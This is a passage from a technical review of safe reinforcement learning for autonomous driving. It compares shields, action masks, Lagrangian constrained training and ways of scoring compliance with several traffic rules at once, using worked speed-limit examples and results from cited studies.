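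Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) give a general version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They call a state *recoverable* if, after the policy takes one more action, a simple backup controller can return the system to a safe region within N steps, without a violation on the way. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over immediately.

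In our sign example, N affects how fast the shield lets the car drive in the 80 km/h zone. Suppose the safe region is "at or below 50 km/h" and the backup brakes at 2 m/s². If N covers only two seconds, the backup can slow the car by about 14 km/h, so the shield would hold the car to about 64 km/h throughout the zone. A longer horizon makes the shield less restrictive but takes more computation.

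Their guarantee is probabilistic because measurements are noisy and the software learns how the system moves from data. The allowed chance of failure is divided among the time steps. If the allowed chance of any violation in an hour of driving is 0.1%, and there are ten steps a second, each step's share is less than 3 in 100 million.

Stopping is an obvious fallback for speed limits, since a stationary car satisfies every maximum. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats a stop as a known safe end state for its simulated car. Stopping in a motorway lane can't be assumed safe, because a fallback there also has to consider the traffic behind.

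### Results from driving studies

In *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios*, Hu, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) used a mask to block actions that would break the speed limit. Their simulated cars merge where two 250 m roads meet, with limits of 72 or 54 km/h. Other masks keep acceleration within a comfortable range and keep a safe distance from the car in front.

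Five times a second, the policy either changes the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² or brakes hard at 4 m/s². Checking the speed only one step ahead is therefore not enough. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² needs ten decisions to bring its acceleration to zero, and it gains another 6.5 km/h in that time unless it brakes hard.

In 100 random test scenarios, the trained policy had no collisions. A standard car-following rule with the same masks succeeded in only 80, so the masks did not prevent every conflict between merging cars. Because every method in the comparison used the masks, the experiment cannot show how much they slow travel or learning. Hu and colleagues also do not report speeding.

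The lane-changing study does compare driving with and without a filter. Its policy drives through recorded German motorway traffic and chooses whether to change lanes. The filter predicts every position that surrounding vehicles could reach and masks any manoeuvre that might overlap with those positions. The ranges in the table cover two types of neural network.

| Filter in training | Filter in testing | Collisions | Goal reached |
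|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
| Yes | Yes | 0% | 75–88% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 87% |
| Yes | No | 23–27% | 25–62% lower than with no filter at all |

The filtered policies drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers in the recordings. However, filtering made them miss their goal more often, especially in dense traffic, where the safety layer left them little room to maneuver.

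Training with the filter needed about one million steps instead of three million. But each step took 5.46 seconds on average instead of 0.112, about 49 times as long, so training overall took 16 times as much computing time. Most of that time went into generating and checking every possible trajectory. A speed-limit mask only compares a few numbers, so it should take far less time.

Other studies found that masks can speed up learning. With the best steering restriction that Delavari and colleagues tested, the policy converged after about one million steps, roughly twice as fast as with the full set of actions, and had a similar success rate. They also describe a system by Guo and colleagues that uses masks to enforce speed limits and ban illegal turns at intersections without traffic lights. It learned within a few hundred episodes and had a higher success rate and average speed than the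 methods it was compared with.

Precomputed shields can grow quickly as the driving model becomes more complex. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield that keeps a 20 m gap between cars on a simulated highway. Computing it takes 0.1 seconds with two lanes and a fixed speed, but 50 seconds with three lanes and a variable speed, which also makes the shield about 650 times as large.

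Recent papers still give little data on how much speeding these methods prevent. *EvoPlan* reports collisions, red-light violations, total infractions and the number of replaced actions, but does not count speeding separately. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* measures violations of its safe-speed rule, but does not use a filter. The violation rate was 2–3% after imitation learning and stayed below 0.1% for most of the reinforcement learning, so a filter would have few violations left to prevent in that system.

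### Wrong maps and misread signs

A filter enforces whatever limit it receives, even if that limit is wrong. If an old map shows 80 km/h on a road that now has a limit of 50, the filter will allow the car to drive at 80. A limit that is too low is also dangerous. If the car's camera reads a 30 km/h sign on a slip road and the system applies it to the motorway, the filter will force the car to brake in fast traffic, whatever the policy has learned. A policy trained with a penalty instead would receive the same wrong limit, but the rest of its reward could still discourage sudden braking.

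According to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, the guarantee from restricting actions holds only if the system observes its state correctly within known noise bounds, so engineers have to verify the perception software too. A margin of 1 or 2 km/h may be enough to cover errors in measuring the car's own speed. Margins do not help with misread signs, because mistaking 50 for 80 is an error of 30 km/h.

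The usual way to reduce such errors is to combine the map with the camera. Suppose the map shows too high a limit at 1% of signs, the camera misses 5% of them, and the car obeys the lower of the two values. If the errors are independent, the car will use too high a limit at only one sign in 2,000. They are unlikely to be independent at roadworks, where the map is out of date and the temporary signs are easy to miss. The car will also obey any false low reading from either source.

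Designers can reduce that danger by making the car brake gently for an unconfirmed sign. At 1 m/s², the car takes 150 m to slow from 80 to 50 km/h, which gives it time to find a second sign. But if the first reading was right, the car spends longer above the limit. No filter can avoid both unnecessary braking and speeding when the limit is uncertain, so anyone claiming strict enforcement should state how accurate the limit data are.

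### Training with the filter and driving without it

The 23–27% collision rate in the lane-changing study is the strongest evidence that a policy can become dependent on its filter. According to the study, the filtered policies never learned to handle dangerous situations because they never experienced them in training. This supports Talamini and colleagues' concern about drivers that never learn the rules.

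One solution is to always drive with the filter and switch to the fallback if the filter fails. Another is to train without the filter and add it afterwards, which in that study performed no worse than the better of the two filtered policies. Training without the filter seems attractive for speed limits because speeding in a simulator harms nobody.

Capping the car's speed can cause problems when the policy plans around speeds above the cap. Suppose the policy learns to overtake a lorry travelling at 45 km/h by driving at 60 km/h. If the car must gain 40 m on the lorry, overtaking takes about 10 seconds. With a cap at 50 km/h, it takes about 29 seconds, possibly in the oncoming lane. The policy should therefore train with the cap for at least part of the time, or the filter should check whether the car can finish overtaking before letting it start.

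Researchers also disagree about what a policy should learn when a shield changes its action. Suppose the car is at the 50 km/h limit, the policy picks "accelerate" and the shield substitutes "hold speed". If the training data pair "accelerate" with the reward for a lawful step, the policy learns that accelerating is harmless and will speed once the shield is removed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic, which estimates future rewards, on the executed action. *RECREG* (2026) also finds it inadequate to treat the proposed action as the executed one, and changes how the policy learns its value estimates. The survey's experiments favour the simpler method of keeping the proposed action in the data and subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. This gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, while learning from the executed action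 made results worse when a shield replaced actions. The tests used a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, so the ranking may differ for cars. The penalty makes sense for a speed limit because it trains the policy to stop proposing the forbidden acceleration.

### Emergencies where speed might help

A strict limit could stop a car from accelerating out of danger, which is why Jaeger and colleagues keep theirs soft.

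However, accelerating usually achieves less than braking. If a car travelling at 50 km/h accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it reaches 64 km/h and ends up 4 m ahead of where it would have been at constant speed. If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops within the two seconds, almost 16 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. Enforcing the speed limit therefore removes little that would help the car avoid a hazard ahead.

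The objection is stronger when the danger comes from behind or the car has to merge. The lane-changing study excluded collisions that the policy did not cause, such as another vehicle rear-ending its car. Its collision rate of zero therefore provides no evidence about the case where accelerating would help most.

Hu and colleagues built an exception into their mask that lets merging cars exceed the limit in the last 100 m before the merge point. This is generous, because a car entering that stretch at 54 km/h and accelerating at 2 m/s² would reach 90 km/h if no other mask restricted it. A narrower exception could allow an extra 10 km/h for three seconds, and only when the software predicts a collision at every lawful speed. California's approval rules leave room for such a departure. Because the condition is part of the mask, a larger progress reward cannot widen the exception.

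## Training under a constraint instead of a penalty

Under constrained training, as under a penalty, the policy can still speed, but the designer decides how much speeding to accept and the training software searches for a penalty large enough to keep speeding within that amount. In the constrained Markov decision process introduced earlier, training maximises the expected total reward J_r(π) of a policy π while keeping its expected total cost J_c(π), here for speeding, within a budget d. The budget is in a unit that people can debate, such as seconds above the limit per drive, whereas a penalty weight is in points that have no meaning outside the reward function.

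### Seconds above the limit or excess speed

The simplest cost is time, so that each tenth of a second above 50 km/h costs 0.1 s. The alternative is to add up the excess speed:

$$c_{\text{time}} = \begin{cases} \Delta t & \text{if } v > L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_{\text{excess}} = \max\{v - L,\, 0\}\,\Delta t$$

With speeds in metres per second, the second cost comes out in metres. It is the extra distance that the car covers by speeding. A car that drives at 60 km/h for ten seconds on our road uses 10 s of the first cost and 27.8 m of the second. With these amounts as budgets, the car could speed for the following times:

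| Speed | Budget of 10 s | Budget of 27.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| 51 km/h | 10 s | 100 s |
| 60 km/h | 10 s | 10 s |
| 130 km/h | 10 s | 1.25 s |

Under the time budget, the car saves the most time by driving as fast as it can for the ten seconds it may exceed the limit. At 130 km/h it would finish the kilometre about 16 seconds early, ignoring the time it needs to speed up and slow down. Under the distance budget it finishes two seconds early however it spreads the speeding, because the 27.8 m it may gain would take two seconds to drive at 50 km/h. If the budget counted the squared excess speed instead, mild, steady speeding would use the least of it for a given time saving. A designer can also require the policy to meet both the time and distance budgets.

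Discounting weakens any of these budgets. With γ at 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, a car that speeds continuously after the first minute adds only about a quarter of the discounted cost of speeding for one step at the start. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a separate discount factor for the cost. For drives of finite length, a designer could set that factor to 1 so that every second counts equally.

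### How training finds the price

The usual way to solve the problem is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the *multiplier*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price of violation. Training repeats three steps:

1. The software drives a batch of trips with the current policy and records the average reward and the average cost, Ĵ_c.
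2. It adjusts the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. It changes the price according to λ ← max{0, λ + α(Ĵ_c − d)}, where α sets the size of the change.

Suppose a car drives for a fixed time and earns one point per metre. The cost is the extra distance it covers by speeding, the budget is 5 m per drive, α is 0.02 and λ starts at 0.4.

| Batch | Average cost | λ before | Change | λ after |
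|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 m | 0.40 | 0.02 × (35 − 5) = +0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 m | 1.00 | 0.02 × (15 − 5) = +0.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2 m | 1.20 | 0.02 × (2 − 5) = −0.06 | 1.14 |

At first, an extra metre earns 1 point and incurs a deduction of 0.4, so the car gains 0.6 points on each extra metre by speeding. When the deduction is 1.2, the car loses 0.2 points on each extra metre, and the new policy speeds less than the budget allows. The third update therefore lowers the deduction.

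If the cost stays below 5 m, λ keeps falling until it is below 1 and speeding again gains more reward than the penalty takes away. The best speed then jumps from the limit to the car's maximum, as it does with a fixed linear penalty. No value of λ makes an average of 5 m the single best outcome, so λ may swing back and forth around 1 during training, and the finished policy depends partly on when training stops.

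### Compared with a fixed weight

While λ is fixed, this is ordinary training with a linear penalty. *How to Learn from Risk* (2022), a paper on driving strategies, describes Lagrangian solutions as adding the constraint costs to the reward as a potentially large penalty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) cites a penalty method with a fixed weight that is equivalent to the constrained problem as long as the weight exceeds the largest multiplier. However, the designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance, and a weight that is far too large can make training unstable.

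A multiplier has the advantage of adjusting to changes in the rest of the reward. If someone doubles the reward per metre on our road, a fixed penalty of 1.5 points per extra metre no longer deters speeding, while a multiplier would rise from about 1 to about 2. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found in robot simulations that tasks with higher returns needed larger penalties. Returns also rise during training, so a penalty weight that suits a trained policy may be too large early on.

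The multiplier is adjusted only during training. The finished policy has no multiplier and does not track seconds above the limit, so a car that stayed within its budget in dense simulated traffic may exceed it on empty roads.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced the best-known alternative, usually called CPO. Each update looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and has a predicted cost within the budget, rather than gradually adjusting a multiplier from batch to batch. The prediction is approximate, so the new policy can still exceed the budget.

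### What an average permits

If the budget is an average of one second above the limit per drive, a policy could speed the whole way on one drive in 60 and obey the limit on the rest, since our kilometre takes 60 seconds at 60 km/h. The budget still limits how common long breaches are. At most one drive in ten can include ten seconds or more of speeding, because those drives alone would use up the budget.

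The average also covers all the training roads together, so the policy will tend to speed where doing so increases its reward most. With a separate budget for school zones, obeying the limit on motorways would no longer offset speeding in school zones.

In theory, a zero budget removes this freedom, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if the car never speeds. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* and set a zero budget for multi-lane traffic. However, no policy could meet that budget, because one of their costs rises smoothly towards the road edge and is slightly above zero even in the middle of a lane. A speeding cost doesn't have this problem, because it is exactly zero at any lawful speed.

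The multiplier λ causes a different problem when d = 0. The term Ĵ_c − d is then never negative, so λ can rise but never fall, and one bad batch early in training raises it permanently. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) measured the effect in CarGoal1, a task in which a simulated robot car heads for a goal among hazards. With d = 0 and no tolerance, the policy earned a return of 13.3 and still had a cost of 0.8. With a tolerance of 0.0001, λ could fall again, and the policy earned a return of 28.4 at a cost of 1.8.

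The software also has to estimate the average from a limited number of drives. If a policy speeds on one drive in 1,000, about 90% of 100-drive batches will contain no speeding, and those batches provide no signal for reducing it.

### When the multiplier overshoots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings in λ with control theory. The standard update adds up past overruns, which engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps rising as long as the cost is above its limit, even if the cost is falling fast, and is too high by the time the policy complies. They add two terms to λ, one for the size of the current overrun and one for how quickly the cost is changing.

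How much this helps varies from task to task. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compared the standard update with Stooke's and with a newer controller on simulated robot cars. In one task, the policy violated the constraint for 90% of training with the standard update, 85% with Stooke's and 50% with the newer controller. In another, the figures were 47%, 53% and 21%, so Stooke's version did slightly worse than the standard update. These rates describe training, and a policy may violate the constraint less once training ends.

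Some policies never get their cost down to the budget. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained three other constrained algorithms on FormulaOne, a simulated racing task, with a budget of 25. All three met the budget on the easiest level, but on both harder levels they exceeded it while earning almost no reward, and the worst ended at a cost of 133. The paper attributes this to the algorithms responding only to costs already incurred. A speed limit should be easier to anticipate, because the car can measure its own speed and, if the map is right, look up the limit ahead.

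### Limits for each drive or each step

Designers can also write the constraint so that it applies to single drives or single moments. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review the many forms in use and how they relate mathematically. Three matter most for a speed limit:

| Constraint | Example for our road | Speeding it still permits |
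|---|---|---|
| Average | Expected time above 50 km/h is at most 1 s per drive | One drive in 60 at 60 km/h throughout |
| Probabilistic | At most 1% of drives spend more than 1 s above 50 km/h | Up to 1 s on every drive, and any amount on one drive in 100 |
| Step by step | Speed is at most 50 km/h at every step | None |

A probabilistic constraint needs to specify whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole drive. If each of the 720 steps on our road has an independent 99.9% chance of compliance, only 49% of drives will be free of speeding.

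In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) consider state-wise constraints, which apply at every step, essential for tasks such as autonomous driving. These constraints match a speed limit best, since the law does not let a driver offset a fast minute with a slow one. But they are harder to train for, and the resulting guarantees are often weaker than the name suggests. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) aims to satisfy the constraint in expectation, and *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) with high probability. Neither method checks every action in the car, as a shield does.

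One approach replaces the single multiplier with a second neural network that sets a separate multiplier, λ(s), for each state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes this as a response to constraints that only limit the average over a trip. The multiplier could then be high just before a 50 km/h sign and low on an open stretch. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the extra network makes the oscillation worse and can wrongly penalise safe states that lie close to dangerous ones. On our road, the car could then stay at 45 km/h because 51 is heavily penalised. The paper adds a quadratic penalty for violations to steady the training.

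### Constraints against fixed penalties in driving tests

In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to cross an intersection in the CARLA simulator with one car a metre behind, another alongside and a cyclist who might run the red light. The baseline was PPO, a common training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. Its reward included fixed penalties for collisions and collision risk. PPO-Lagrangian adds limits on both, with learned multipliers.

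*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares two versions of a deep Q-network on simulated highways in CARLA, one with fixed penalties for collisions and the other with a Lagrangian constraint. A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

| Test | Collisions with fixed penalties | Collisions with a learned multiplier | Change in speed or reward |
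|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (Lian and colleagues) | 44% of drives | 23% | Average speed fell from 14.2 to 11.2 km/h |
| Two-lane highway (Yan and colleagues) | 91% | 3% | Reward rose from −161 to 169 |
| Merging (Yan and colleagues) | 3% | 43% | Reward fell from 182 to 20 |
| Leaving the highway (Yan and colleagues) | 38% | 60% | Reward fell from −39 to −78 |

The constraint reduced collisions in two tests and increased them in the other two. Yan and colleagues report that the Lagrangian version varied widely in training and sometimes nearly collapsed. The fixed-penalty version is a weak baseline on the two-lane road, where it crashed on nine out of ten drives, so better weights might have closed much of the gap between the two versions there. A simple check that blocked unsafe actions did better than either, with no collisions in the first two highway tests and a 0.3% collision rate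 in the third.

At the intersection, even the successful policies seem to have exceeded their collision limits by a wide margin. Each collision counts as 50 toward a limit of 0.1 per drive for each of the three nearby road users, which allows about one crash in 500 drives with each of them. PPO-Lagrangian crashed on 23% of drives. Lian and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to whichever constraint is most urgent, crashed on 9% and averaged 13.3 km/h. CPO's collision rate was 34%, slightly above the 31% of TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on.

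Multipliers can also work against each other. For example, braking for the cyclist raises the risk of being hit by the car behind. Lian and colleagues found that some pairs of constraints often pushed the policy in opposite directions during training. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) found that two conflicting constraints of equal rank led to a compromise that fully satisfied neither, which is a reason to rank them.

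*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) used traffic rules as constraints in a highway study, requiring the car to keep right and limiting its lane changes. A random search over 50 settings of the penalty weights produced policies that were either fast with many violations or compliant but slow. The paper concludes that good settings are hard to find for both fixed penalties and Lagrangian methods, and instead builds the constraints into how the policy estimates future reward.

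### Few of the costs include speeding

Most driving experiments with constrained training count collisions and departures from the road. Lian and colleagues count collisions and collision risk. Yan and colleagues limit the car to 10 m/s, so their tests cannot show whether it would speed. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) counts collisions, leaving the road and driving against traffic. *CRLLK* (2025), which tested lane keeping in simulation and in the real world, sets budgets for lane and collision costs.

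Designers often keep speed in the reward even when they could constrain it. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), the car earns 0.1 points for driving close to the average speed of the traffic and loses 0.5 for driving much faster or slower. The constraint covers collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected decisions. If the surrounding traffic is speeding, this reward encourages the car to speed too.

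Labels can hide the omission of speeding, as in the driving simulator MetaDrive. *MetaDrive* (2021), which introduced the simulator, reports a "traffic rule violation rate" that measures driving off the road, and its reward increases with speed. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later built tasks on the simulator with a cost that includes speeding, collisions and leaving the road. The cost adds the three together, so a policy can speed more and still meet the budget if it crashes less. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these tasks with a budget of 10 but mentions only collisions and off-road driving when it describes the cost.

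Missing speed-limit data may be part of the explanation. According to *V-Max* (2025), a training framework for driving policies, Waymo's widely used dataset of recorded drives contains no speed limits. V-Max assumes a limit of 70 mph on highways. On other roads, it assigns the lowest limit that the recorded driver did not exceed, so no recorded driver counts as speeding there.

Three studies come closer to testing a speed limit on the road. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared PPO with PPO-Lagrangian on recorded German motorway traffic, with limits of 30 and 35 m/s (108 and 126 km/h). Both broke the limits often. In many scenarios the car started above the limit because the recorded driver was going that fast, so the software counted a violation whatever the policy did. A fairer test would have given the car time to slow down before counting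 violations.

*DRIVE* (2025) reports speed-limit violation rates at two recorded locations. At the first, a method labelled CPO broke the limit in 2.9% of cases, against 4.3% for what appears to be an unconstrained baseline. At the second, the rates were 5.6% for CPO and 5.3% for the baseline. These differences are too small and inconsistent to favour either method.

In the third and most recent paper, *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote driving rules in a formal logic and had software monitor compliance during training in CARLA. They list speeding as a violation but do not report its rate. The collision rate was 0.26 for plain PPO, 0.23 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.14 to 0.17 for two versions with the formal rules. These differences are uncertain because each method had only three training runs, with a spread of about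 0.1 between runs. The best policy completed only 24% of its routes, and plain PPO about 1%, so these cars had not learned to drive well enough for a speed limit to matter much.

Walking robots provide a more direct test of a speed constraint. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) trained six simulated robots with budgets based on half the speed an unconstrained robot reached. On one robot, a Lagrangian method earned more reward than the paper's own algorithm but exceeded its budget by nearly 9%. With the same error, a car allowed ten seconds above the speed limit would spend almost eleven seconds above it.

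## Scoring compliance with several traffic laws at once

On an ordinary street, a driver may have to keep to the speed limit, stay well behind the car in front and yield at a crossing, all within a few seconds. In law, each breach counts separately, so a generous following distance does not excuse a failure to yield. A reward function has to combine compliance with all three rules into one number, and some ways of doing this give an unlawful drive a higher score than a lawful one.

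### Four drives under four formulas

Suppose the car on our 50 km/h road follows another vehicle towards a zebra crossing. It should stay at least 2 s behind that vehicle and reach the crossing at least 2 s after a pedestrian has left it. Each rule gets its own score, which is positive when the car complies and negative when it does not. The car gains a tenth of a point for every km/h below the limit and one point for every second beyond the required two. It loses points at the same rates for driving above the limit or leaving less than two seconds.

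| Drive | Speed | Gap ahead | Time after pedestrian | Sum | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 48 km/h (+0.2) | 2.2 s (+0.2) | 2.2 s (+0.2) | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Fails to yield | 41 km/h (+0.9) | 2.9 s (+0.9) | 1.4 s (−0.6) | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.6 |
| Slightly fast and close | 51 km/h (−0.1) | 1.9 s (−0.1) | 2.9 s (+0.9) | 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.81 | −0.1 |
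| Breaks all three rules | 56 km/h (−0.6) | 1.5 s (−0.5) | 1.4 s (−0.6) | −1.7 | −0.57 | 0.08 | −0.6 |

The lawful drive ranks third by sum. The drive that cuts in too soon after the pedestrian ranks first, because its low speed and long gap add 1.8 points and its failure to yield subtracts only 0.6. The average gives the same ranking, since it is the sum divided by three.

To calculate the product, each score is first converted to a factor of 1 if the car complies, or 1 plus the (negative) score if it does not. The raw scores should not be multiplied because two breaches would give a positive number. The product and the minimum both rank the lawful drive first, but they differ on the two worst drives. The minimum treats these as equal, even though one breaks a single rule and the other breaks all three.

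A designer can also fix the sum by capping each rule's score at zero, so that compliance adds nothing and a breach still lowers the total. The four drives then score 0, −0.6, −0.2 and −1.7, and only a fully lawful drive gets the highest score. Many of the penalties in earlier sections have this form. The cap prevents compliance with one rule from offsetting a breach of another, but the progress term can still offset a breach of any rule.

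### Multiplying: CaRL

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues used to train their policy, CaRL, multiplies the payment for progress by penalty factors, as described earlier. There are five of them:

| Rule | Factor in CARLA |
|---|---|
| Speed limit | Falls evenly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Lane centre | Falls evenly from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking, except in intersections |
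| Own side of the road | 0 on the pavement or in an oncoming lane |
| Time to collision | 0.5 if a one-second forecast at constant speed predicts a collision |
| Comfort | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car exceeds more of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning |

At 54 km/h on our road, the speed factor is 0.5. The car covers 8% more ground per step than at 50 km/h but receives half the reward per metre, so its reward per step is about 46% lower. If the forecast also predicts a collision, the car receives a quarter of the normal reward per metre. Perfect lane-keeping cannot make up for either breach, because no factor exceeds 1. The speed factor also falls steeply enough that driving at the limit gives the highest reward on any road with a limit above 8 km/h, at least while the car complies with everything else.

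One weakness of multiplication is that a second breach reduces the reward less when the first has already lowered it, and not at all when the first has brought it to zero. Suppose the car passes a stopped lorry by driving in the oncoming lane. The factor for that lane is 0, so the car receives no reward for those metres whether it drives at 50 km/h or 70 km/h. Discounting then gives the car a reason to speed, because it starts receiving rewards again sooner. A collision would still end the episode, but on a clear road nothing in the reward discourages the extra speed.

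A stationary car also earns no reward for a penalty to reduce, so Jaeger and colleagues make some penalties last. In CARLA, the penalty factor for a comfort or time-to-collision breach stays in force for the next 500 simulator steps, which means a car that brakes violently to a halt still loses reward when it sets off again. The speed factor applies only while the car is speeding.

On a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 km long, CaRL had a driving score of 64 out of 100, compared with 22 for Roach and 73 for a hand-written planner with inside information about the test scenarios. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because CaRL trained on 300 million samples, about 30 times as many as earlier work. The driving score also leaves out speeding, so the results give little information about it.

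nuPlan, the benchmark built on recorded drives, uses multiplication for some rules and averaging for others:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{m} s_m \times \frac{5\,s_{\text{collision time}} + 5\,s_{\text{progress}} + 4\,s_{\text{speed limit}} + 2\,s_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

The multiplied scores cover at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and not getting stuck. An at-fault collision can therefore reduce the whole score to zero. A car that gets zero for the speed limit and full marks for everything else still scores 75 out of 100.

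Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL that copies this arrangement, adding the speed, comfort and collision-time terms to progress instead of multiplying progress by them. With traffic that replays the recordings, its overall score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 and its comfort score from 89.1 to 97.1. Its speed-limit score fell from 98.7 to 98.4, and from 99.4 to 99.2 with traffic that reacts to the car. Adding the terms would be expected to lower the speed-limit score, because good scores on other terms can then offset a little speeding. But both drops are tiny, and the second version also trained on twice as many samples.

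In preliminary experiments, the additive reward did worse in CARLA. A parked car gets the full score for speed, comfort and time to collision, and the policy got stuck in the local optimum of staying parked. In nuPlan, the car starts at the recorded driver's speed and may be hit if it stops, which got training past this local optimum. Jaeger and colleagues recommend the additive reward only for maximising the nuPlan score.

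Separate scores for each rule don't measure how often a policy obeys all the rules on the same drive. If a policy obeys each of three rules on 98% of drives, it could obey all three on 98% of drives, if the violations all fall on the same drives, or on only 94%, if it never breaks two rules on the same drive.

### Averaging: three rules from the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, average compliance scores across the rules. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes a camera image and a text description of the car's state and produces throttle and steering commands and a written explanation. It first learned by imitating an automated driver in CARLA, and was then trained with reinforcement learning, with rewards for following the UK Highway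 Code.

For each image, a second model lists facts about the scene, such as a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross, and a logic program works out which rules apply. Training samples four candidate actions and projects the car's motion a short time ahead under each. The checks on the projected motion are simple:

- **Safe speed (Rule 125).** The car must not exceed the lowest of four speed thresholds, set by road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
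- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The gap must be at least a base stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and type of vehicle.
- **Priority (Rule H).** When a pedestrian or cyclist has priority in one of the listed situations, the car must begin to slow down.

Each rule scores +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not, and a rule that does not apply drops out. With n active rules, of which the action passes n_pass, the reward is

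$$R_{\text{rule}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}$$

An action that satisfies all three rules earns a reward of 1.05. An action that keeps a lawful speed and distance but doesn't slow at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting breaks the law, yet still earns a positive reward of (1 + 1 − 1)/3 + 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.37.

A single breach lowers the reward by 2.05/n, where n is the number of rules that apply. The reduction is 2.05 points when only the broken rule applies, but 0.68 when three rules do. Failing to yield therefore lowers the reward least in the busiest scenes, where several rules apply at once. Summing the scores would make the reduction the same every time. Because each score is either +1 or −1, the safe-speed rule works like a flat penalty, whatever the size of the breach.

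The reward also subtracts the squared difference between the candidate action and the automated driver's action. With three active rules, the throttle would have to differ by about 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1, before this term outweighed one breach. The model can therefore learn to follow the rules even where the driver broke them. The driver went too fast on icy roads, so the model trained to imitate it kept to the safe speed in only 43.6% of icy scenes. Reinforcement learning raised this to 100%.

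Across about 3,600 test images, the best of three training algorithms raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. The initial 92.9% hid the fact that the imitation-trained model failed the priority check every time it applied. Priority situations can have made up at most about 7% of what that rate counted. After reinforcement learning, Dagda and colleagues observed no priority violations, but the distance check still failed in about 10% of the cases in which it applied, down from about 13%.

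The experiment described earlier, which removed one rule at a time from the reward, also shows how the rules interact. Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. That fits the results for following distance, where violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without Rule 126 and changed little when another rule was removed. It fits the results for priority less well, because priority violations rose to 6.1% without Rule H but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. One possible reason is that all three rules reward braking, so each helps teach the vehicle to slow down as Rule H requires.

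These were offline tests. The model saw recorded images and predicted the next five actions, but its actions never changed what it saw next. Such a test cannot show:

- whether small errors build up over a drive until the car reaches situations missing from the recordings
- how other road users would respond to the car
- whether the car would reach its destination or crash on the way
- whether a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian would go on to give way

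A policy can also comply with many rules simply by braking. The best policy braked in 38.7% of straight-driving cases, compared with about 30% for the other two algorithms, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. Its throttle and steering were closer to the automated driver's than before, so it had not simply learned to stop, but nobody measured how much its caution would add to travel time. The tests also use the same kind of rule checker as the training. If the second model misses a pedestrian, the checker does not apply the priority rule and records no violation.

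### From legal text to formula

Taking the minimum score across several rules requires a measure of how well a car satisfies each one, rather than only a pass or a fail. Nobody has written down such a measure for most traffic laws. Researchers usually start by translating the law into *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold at which times.

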